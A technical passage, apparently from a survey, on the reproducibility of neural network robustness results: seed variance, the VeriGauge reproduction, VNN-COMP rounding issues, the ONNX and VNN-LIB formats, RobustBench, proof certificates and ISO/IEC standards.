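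For the frost networks, the correlation drops to 0.311 at ε = 0.0006. The networks differ so little that 50 images are too few to test Le and Cao's conclusion that a seed that does well on one set of images can't be relied on to do well on another. Even if all ten networks were equally good, their results on 50 images could vary by chance with a standard deviation of up to 7 points, and the measured standard deviation on all 100 images was only 5.9. A standard correction for test length suggests that about half of the variance at this ε reflects lasting differences between the networks, with a standard deviation of about 4 points.

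The correlations are also imprecise, because each comes from only ten networks. The usual 95% interval runs from −0.40 to 0.79 for the lowest frost correlation and from 0.43 to 0.96 for the highest. These intervals overlap, so the differences in correlation between values of ε may be due to chance.

Le and Cao also object to picking the best seed after verification, since this tunes the seed on the test set. The objection is good if the result is meant to describe a training method, but it is weaker if someone needs just one network to use, because the proofs hold for that network however it was chosen. To estimate how the network will do on new images, the user can choose it using one set of images and report its result on another.

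### Are published gains just luck?

Le and Cao collected the largest improvement reported in each of 11 papers on certified robustness. These improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. On both datasets, the largest spread across seeds exceeded all of these improvements. Le and Cao conclude that improvements of this size are unconvincing.

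They support this with a chi-square test of whether the true standard deviation exceeds the two largest gains, 9.85 and 8.5 points. For MNIST, it clearly does. For the frost networks, the measured standard deviation of 11.8 points is significantly larger than 8.5 (p = 0.046) but not significantly larger than 9.85 (p = 0.17). But 11.8 is the highest of six values, and the other five lie between 4.9 and 6.3, below several of the published gains. A test that allowed for picking the highest of six would probably find no significant difference from 8.5 either.

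Their comparison is too lenient in one respect, because a gain is a difference between the results of two networks. If each result has a standard deviation of s, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41s. With k networks per method, the standard error of the difference between the averages is s√(2/k). The table shows how many networks per method are needed for a gain to equal two standard errors, treating s as known.

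| Standard deviation across seeds | To detect a gain of 9.85 points | To detect a gain of 2.04 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 2 |
| 6 points | 3 | 70 |
| 28.9 points | 69 | 1,606 |

So everything depends on which row applies to the published methods, and the bottom one is unlikely. Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training, whereas the 11 papers use methods designed to produce certifiable networks. In the leaderboard that Li and colleagues compiled, the five best results on MNIST at ε = 0.1 lie between 97.26% and 97.95%, at a limit 14 times the one where Le and Cao's networks collapsed. At ε = 0.3 they lie between 91.95% and 93.20%. Groups using different methods and different seeds would hardly have agreed so closely if the seed alone could move the result by 20 or 30 points. (A leaderboard keeps only the best results, though, and figures near 100% have little room to vary.)

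Several of the 11 papers use randomized smoothing or networks with a built-in limit on their slope. Their certificates don't need branch and bound, so timeouts can't add to the spread. But a standard deviation of even one or two points would cast doubt on the smallest gains, and Le and Cao are right that it can't be detected from a single network.

*CTBench*, a benchmark of certified training methods, gives more direct evidence that uneven tuning inflated some published gains. It retrained the methods with carefully tuned settings and evaluated them with the same verification procedure. Almost all beat their published figures, by about as much as the gain typically reported for a new method over older ones.

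### The VeriGauge case

Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024), in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, describe an attempt to rerun Li and colleagues' benchmark with VeriGauge, the toolkit that Li and colleagues had released for it. They ran into trouble at almost every step:

1. Several packages named in the installation script were out of date or unavailable, so they had to find copies by hand.
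2. A package called cdd contained code for Python 2 and would not install until they corrected it. Their reference list describes it as a tool for moving between folders. It may have been the wrong package, because Python programs also use the name cdd for a geometry library, pycddlib, which they installed too.
3. The code used a part of TensorFlow that version 2 had dropped. Version 1 doesn't run on Python 3.8 or later, so they had to install Python 3.7 separately.
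4. VeriGauge couldn't use their RTX 4090 graphics card. They found an older computer with a GTX 1080, close to the GTX 1080 Ti used for the original MNIST tests.
5. A run of several methods at once exhausted the computer's 16 GB of memory. After they added 64 GB of disk space as a substitute, the program asked for 18.5 GB on a graphics card that had 8 GB.

Sixteen of the tests ran "more or less successfully". Moulton and colleagues looked most closely at the first of these, which used the kReLU verifier on a fully connected MNIST network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons. For each of five ways of training the network, they compared its accuracy on undisturbed images with the published value. Two of the reproduced accuracies were well below the originals. Moulton and colleagues call some of the differences "quite profound" and blame changes in the software.

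The benchmark's results page suggests a simpler explanation. It lists each network's accuracy on all 10,000 test images and on the fixed sample of 100 on which the verifiers ran. The last column below is the standard deviation expected from randomly sampling 100 images, √(p(1 − p)/100), where p is the accuracy on all 10,000.

| Training | Published, 10,000 images | Published, 100 images | Reproduced | Sampling error |
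|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.05% | 95% | 95% | 2.2 points |
| PGD attacks, ε = 0.1 | 98.00% | 98% | 98% | 1.4 |
| CROWN-IBP, ε = 0.1 | 96.89% | 96% | 96% | 1.7 |
| PGD attacks, ε = 0.3 | 83.27% | 78% | 78% | 3.7 |
| CROWN-IBP, ε = 0.3 | 35.87% | 28% | 28% | 4.8 |

CROWN-IBP trains a network using bounds from CROWN and from intervals. All five reproduced figures equal the published ones for the 100 images. Moulton and colleagues almost certainly reproduced the results exactly and then compared them with figures for a different set of images.

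Sampling error can explain the two large gaps. The drop from 83.27% to 78% is 1.4 standard deviations, and the drop from 35.87% to 28% is 1.6. Random samples of 100 images would differ from the full set by at least that much about 16% and 10% of the time, respectively. The results page itself has an even larger gap for a network that Moulton and colleagues didn't examine, with 45.79% on all the images and 37% on the sample.

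None of these figures measures robustness, and the chosen test could have revealed little about it. In the published results, every kReLU run on this network timed out, giving a certified accuracy of 0% at every ε and an average time of 60 seconds. Any verifier that was too slow would have produced the same result. The case is good evidence that research software can become very hard to install within a few years, but not that the benchmark's numbers were wrong.

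### How much 100 images can tell

Li and colleagues used 100 images because verification is slow. At 60 seconds per image, one verifier needs about a day for 14 networks, and running all the verifiers and settings took about two and a half months. With all 10,000 images, the same work could have taken 20 years.

A small sample gives a wide margin of error. If half the images in a sample of 100 are certified, the 95% margin for the share among all similar images is about 10 percentage points either way. The margin falls to about 3 points with 1,000 images and 1 point with 10,000. At a certified accuracy of 95%, the margins are a little under half as wide.

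Comparing two networks on the same images can be more precise, because images on which both succeed or both fail don't affect the difference. Suppose network A gets 60 proofs out of 100 and network B gets 55. A might succeed on every image where B does, and on five more. If each network were equally likely to be the one that succeeds when only one does, all five images would go to the same network only 6% of the time. But if A alone succeeds on 20 images and B alone on 15, a gap of at least five would occur about half the time under the same assumption. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from them how strong the evidence is.

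Testing two networks on the same images doesn't remove the effect of the training seed. A comparison on all 10,000 test images can show very precisely which network is proved robust on more of them, but it provides little evidence about which training method would do better after retraining.

### The same network on another computer

A verifier can finish more proofs within the time limit on a faster computer. On the network with 24,042 neurons, AI2 took 48.9 seconds per image on average, and the limit was 60. A computer that took a quarter longer would raise the average to 61 seconds, so many of the 90 proofs would probably become timeouts, with no change to the network or the verifier. Le and Cao tried to avoid this effect by using a quarter of a modern H100 graphics card, which has about the same peak speed as the whole V100 available in the verification competition.

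Rounding can make a counterexample valid on one computer and invalid on another, although a difference in speed can't turn a proof into a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some counterexamples violated the property on the computer that found them but not on the one that checked them. The organisers had not noticed this in earlier competitions.

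They therefore scored the competition twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on the checking computer. The second also accepted counterexamples whose output fell short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. These additional counterexamples contradicted more proofs, so the number of wrong answers rose. The figures below are for the regular track.

| Tool | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, with tolerance | Score, exact check | Score, with tolerance |
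|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1566.9 | 1600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1430.2 | 1360.1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1228.4 | 1218.5 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 593.3 | 529.0 |

The tolerance turned 433 credited proofs into wrong answers. Of these, 382 came from SobolBox, whose "proofs" are only failed searches. The other six tools lost 51 of their 6,432 proofs, or 0.8%. As a result, NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place, while the top four stayed in order.

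In each of these 51 cases, another tool's counterexample missed by no more than a millionth, whether or not hardware was the cause. Kaulen and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed with the hardware. Some of the 51 proofs may be correct for the exact network, and under the 2026 rules a near miss would not have overturned them. Kaulen and colleagues suggest looking for counterexamples that hold on several hardware platforms. On most networks, an attack could find these by continuing past the decision boundary until the margin is clearly negative, as long as it stays within ε.

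## What has to be fixed and reported for others to get the same result?

To repeat a robustness result, another team needs the same network, the same question about it, the same program and a suitable computer. Shared formats and platforms now exist for each of these, but they leave out details that only the original team can report.

### The network file

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a file format that stores a network's weights together with the operations that use them. An ONNX file specifies the padding and the order of the layers, which a phrase like "a small convolutional network" leaves out. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) also point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that people can verify the same file they deploy, without rewriting the network for the verifier.

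The ONNX file doesn't determine every output to the last digit. ONNX has no formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what each operation computes), and its informal definitions change between releases. A working group formed in 2024 to write formal definitions for part of ONNX, but it had not announced a release date when Roy and colleagues wrote their paper. They add that people sometimes don't record which ONNX version they used.

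Preprocessing can also be left out. If the ONNX file scales the inputs by a standard deviation, ε applies to the ordinary 0–1 colour values. If a separate script does the scaling, a second team can have the right weights and still test the wrong ε.

### The property file

VNN-LIB is the matching format for properties. A VNN-LIB file, called a query, describes the counterexample that the verifier should look for. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so developers wrote their own parsers, and Ladner and colleagues report that the tools accepted slightly different versions of the language. Version 1.0 also had no number types and allowed only one network with one input and one output. To check a property involving two networks, users had to merge them into one ONNX file, so the file they verified was different from the one they deployed.

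Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the replacement in December 2025, and the competition first used it in 2026. A query in the new format starts with the version number. For the two-input network at ε = 0.4, the rest could read:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] -0.4))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.4))
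(assert (>= X[0,1] -0.4))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.4))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
```

Here X[0,0] and X[0,1] are x1 and x2, Y[0,0] is the score of the correct class, and Y[0,1] is the score of the wrong class. The first four assertions set the allowed region, and the last one requires the wrong class to score at least as high as the correct one, so "unsat" means the prediction is robust.

Writing out the property as a query settles details that a sentence in a paper leaves open, such as whether a tie counts as a counterexample. Here it does, because the last assertion uses <=. At ε = 0.5 the query has a solution, (0.5, 0), but it would have none if the last <= were <. Constants in a query are decimals, so a value such as 8/255 is rounded, and rounding it to 0.0314 makes the allowed region slightly larger.

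The type "real" lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although a computer rounds when it runs the network. Roy and colleagues included this type because many verifiers already work this way. With the type "float32", a proof must hold for the network in single precision.

By design, a query doesn't specify an ONNX file. The user pairs the two when starting the verifier, so people can re-export a network without rewriting their queries. But this means the query alone doesn't identify the weights. The safest solution is to publish each pair of files with checksums, short codes that change if a file's contents change.

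Daggitt's team also released ready-made parsers, which ran between 2 and 1,000 times as fast as those in some existing verifiers. The parsers' version numbers are easy to confuse with those of the format. According to PyPI's *VNN-LIB Python*, versions 1.0.* of the Python package read VNN-LIB 2.0, and version 0.0.1 reads VNN-LIB 1.0. In the 2026 competition, tools fell back on the 1.0 file when the 2.0 file contained something they didn't recognise, so a report should name the file that the tool used.

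### The program and the computer

In 2026 the competition's organisers released their evaluation platform as open source. The platform follows the same steps on a private server as on the competition's rented machines. On a private server, it runs each tool inside a Docker container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. Tool developers have to supply scripts that install and run their tool automatically.

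Containers and scripts like these would have prevented much of the trouble with missing packages in the VeriGauge case. But a container doesn't include the graphics card or its driver, which also caused trouble in that case. Moulton and colleagues recommend containers but warn that they don't replace documentation.

Licences are another obstacle. Of the six highest-placed tools in 2026, only vibecheck needed no licence for commercial or closed-source software. α,β-CROWN needs a licence for a commercial solver on certain benchmarks, NeuralSAT uses the same solver, NNV and CORA need MATLAB, and PyRAT is closed source.

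A reported time limit needs to state whether it includes startup time. The organisers measure how long each tool takes to start on tiny networks and don't count that time against the limit. If another team counts it, its runs will have less time for the search. The organisers also specify ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12 for rechecking counterexamples. The processor can still differ, because the check runs on the type of machine that the tool's developers chose.

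### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking and a library of downloadable networks, does a similar job for attacks. It sets ε to 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. The maintainers run AutoAttack on every submitted network, and anyone can load a network and repeat the test with a few lines of code.

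To keep this automatic, RobustBench excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for every input. AutoAttack could fail on these networks even if they weren't robust. Croce and colleagues accept that the exclusions may bias the ranking, and say they will relax them once reliable standard tests exist.

AutoAttack can still overstate the robustness of an eligible network. It raises a warning when its result looks unreliable, and the maintainers then try adaptive attacks. Outsiders can also submit stronger results. The ranking therefore has two columns, one for AutoAttack alone and one for the lowest robust accuracy from any attack. In an early version, the top CIFAR-10 network had 66.58% in the first column and 66.56% in the second, a difference of two images in 10,000.

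Another team should try to reproduce the first column, while the second is the better upper bound on the true share. Small differences in the first column can be due to chance, because AutoAttack makes random choices. Croce and colleagues measured how much its results for a few networks vary with the random seed.

### A record for one input

None of these formats or platforms records everything about a run. The table records the earlier proof at ε = 0.4 and the earlier PGD search at ε = 0.6, both on the two-input network.

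| Item | Verifier | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network | relu(x1 + x2) and relu(x1 − x2); scores 1 and their sum | Same |
| Preprocessing | None | None |
| Input and correct class | (0, 0), first class | Same |
| Norm and ε | ℓ∞, 0.4 | ℓ∞, 0.6 |
| Valid range of inputs | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Program | CROWN with ReLU splitting, by hand | PGD, by hand |
| Settings | Split z1, then z2 | Loss −m(x), step size 0.2, stop at the first counterexample |
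| Randomness | None | Start at (−0.1, 0.3) |
| Budget | No limit; used 3 final pieces | 10 steps, no restarts; used 3 steps |
| Arithmetic and hardware | Exact, no computer | Exact, no computer |
| Outcome | Proved robust | Counterexample |
| Evidence | Lower bound of 0.2 on every piece | (0.5, 0.6), margin −0.1 |

For a real network, the first entry would be the checksum of the ONNX file, and the input would be identified by its index in a named test set. The program needs a version number and a commit, which identifies the exact state of its source code. Settings need to be written out even when they are the defaults, because a later release may change them. A random seed isn't enough on its own, because another version of the software may produce a different starting point from the same seed.

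The valid range of pixel values matters for images because an attack that isn't limited to this range may return a "counterexample" that isn't a valid image. For example, a black pixel can only get lighter. In a VNN-LIB file, the range is part of the bounds on each input.

The two runs put the robustness radius between 0.4 and 0.6. Readers can narrow this range if the record includes the counterexample itself, not just the word "counterexample". If they move it in a straight line towards (0, 0), the prediction stays wrong until the distance is about 0.545, which is a tighter upper bound than 0.6.

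### A record for a test set

Results for a test set need one line per input, including inputs that the network misclassifies before any perturbation. The next example uses CROWN without splitting and a PGD attack that starts from the original input, both at ε = 0.25.

| Input | CROWN's lower bound | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | Found nothing | Robust |
| (0.2, 0) | −0.05 | Found nothing | Undecided |
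| (0.4, 0) | −0.35 | (0.65, 0), margin −0.3 | Not robust |
| (−3, 0) | 1 | Found nothing | Robust |
| (0.6, 0) | Not run | Not run | Wrong from the start |

Certified accuracy is 2 out of 5, or 40%, and robust accuracy is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Leaving out the undecided and misclassified inputs would give 2 out of 3, or 67%, which is higher than either. With the full list, readers can calculate whichever figure they need. They can also run a stronger verifier on just the undecided input. The verifier would prove that input robust, since its radius is 0.3.

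For a real test set, the report should separate undecided inputs into timeouts, crashes, memory failures and inconclusive bounds, because more time might resolve a timeout but not necessarily the others. The summary also needs a confidence interval that reflects the number of inputs. If the claim is about a training method, the report should list the result for every retrained network, because an average hides how much the networks differ.

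### Checking a counterexample and checking a proof

Checking a saved counterexample takes one forward pass. Counterexamples for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take up only about 123 megabytes in single precision. They shouldn't be saved as ordinary image files, because rounding could restore the correct prediction.

A proof of robustness is much harder to check than a counterexample, because "unsat" is a statement about every allowed input. Usually the reader has to run the verifier again, which takes as long as before and repeats any bug. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) attributes the difference to verification being NP-complete. If a counterexample exists, it is itself short evidence of that, but nobody knows how to give short evidence in every case where none exists.

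The same paper describes a version of the verifier Marabou that writes out its proof as a tree, with one branch for every case it considered. For each final case, the proof contains weights for the linear constraints. Multiplying each constraint by its weight and adding the results produces an impossible statement. By Farkas' lemma, a result from linear programming, such weights exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

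The proof at ε = 0.4 on the two-input network can take this form. Suppose there is a counterexample, so the margin is at most 0 and the two ReLU outputs add up to at least 1. The three cases then give:

- z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0: 1 ≤ z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≤ 0.8
- z1 ≥ 0 and z2 < 0: 1 ≤ z1 = x1 + x2 ≤ 0.8
- z1 < 0: 1 ≤ relu(z2) ≤ z2/2 + 0.4 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.4 ≤ 0.8

Every case ends in 1 ≤ 0.8, which is false. In the first case, the constraint x1 ≤ 0.4 has weight 2. The checker only has to confirm that the arithmetic is correct, that the line replacing the ReLU in the third case is valid, and that the three cases cover all inputs, none of which requires a search.

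Real proofs can have a huge number of cases, and according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) found that much of the stored material is unnecessary. During its search, Marabou derives many intermediate facts about the ranges of neurons and never uses some of them. Isac and colleagues trace each contradiction back to the facts it depends on and delete the rest. Depending on the benchmark, this reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

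If a rounding error leads the verifier to a wrong conclusion, the check fails at that case and the user gets a warning. The check can also fail when the conclusion is right but the stored weights are slightly off. Another solver that produces proofs can then supply a new proof for that case.

The checker could also have bugs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first checker for neural network proofs that is itself proved correct. *TorchLean* (2026) uses Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It uses a small checker to examine the bounds or certificates that outside verifiers export, rather than trusting those verifiers. A full Lean version of α,β-CROWN is unfinished.

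It is not yet practical to require certificates for published results. Much of the work on certificates builds on Marabou, which proved far fewer of VeriStress-GT's paired-ReLU instances than α,β-CROWN did. Certificates also lack a common file format, although Roy and colleagues have received a proposal to add one to VNN-LIB. Until the strongest verifiers export proofs that others can check, their users should at least publish everything needed to rerun the verification.

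### Standards and the law

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission have published two documents on the robustness of neural networks, numbered 24029-1 and 24029-2. The first, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview with no requirements. It describes a six-step workflow: state the goals, plan the tests, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the network is robust enough. The plan is a written protocol that covers the design, the analysis and the record-keeping. Writing it before the tests helps because a team that chooses ε after seeing the results can pick the value that favours its own network.

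The second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), does contain requirements. A stability test has to define the inputs and outputs it covers and the expected property. A comparison of networks is accurate only if they perform the same task and are tested on the same domain with the same objective.

These are sensible minimum conditions, but a misleading comparison can meet all of them. The MNIST networks net and relu_4_1024 satisfy them at every ε, yet their ranking reverses as ε changes. The clause on stability also doesn't require reporting software versions, seeds, time limits or the number of timeouts.

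In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness. It says technical measures should address adversarial examples where appropriate, but it sets no norm, ε or pass mark. Harmonised European standards are supposed to provide more detail, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. JTC 21, the European committee responsible for these standards, also collaborated on ISO/IEC 24029-2. But that document lets its users choose the inputs and property, so two companies could both follow it and report figures that aren't comparable.

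### Costs and side effects

Researchers can't always release everything. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced a code-sharing policy in 2019, Pineau and colleagues heard objections that some datasets are confidential, some software is proprietary, and some experiments need more computing power than most readers have. For confidential data, they suggest adding results on a public dataset.

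Even when code is available, many people may not look at it. In a survey of the conference's reviewers, they reported in 5,298 responses that a paper came with code, in 2,255 that they had looked at it, and in 1,315 that it had helped with the review. A short record in a standard form is more likely to be read than a large code repository.

A fixed benchmark also encourages people to tune their methods to it. Croce and colleagues note that researchers have tested new ℓ∞ attacks so often on the same two defences that some attacks may already overfit to them. Defences can also overfit to an attack. A developer who tries fifty versions of a defence and keeps the one that scores highest under AutoAttack will tend to favour versions on which AutoAttack happens to miss counterexamples. This bias can arise unintentionally, and rerunning the evaluation won't reveal it.

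RobustBench addresses this by accepting results from other attacks. Developers can tune verifiers to the competition's benchmarks, so a further precaution is to draw new test inputs at random once the code and settings are final. If a tool settles far fewer of the new inputs than of comparable old ones, part of its earlier success probably came from tuning.
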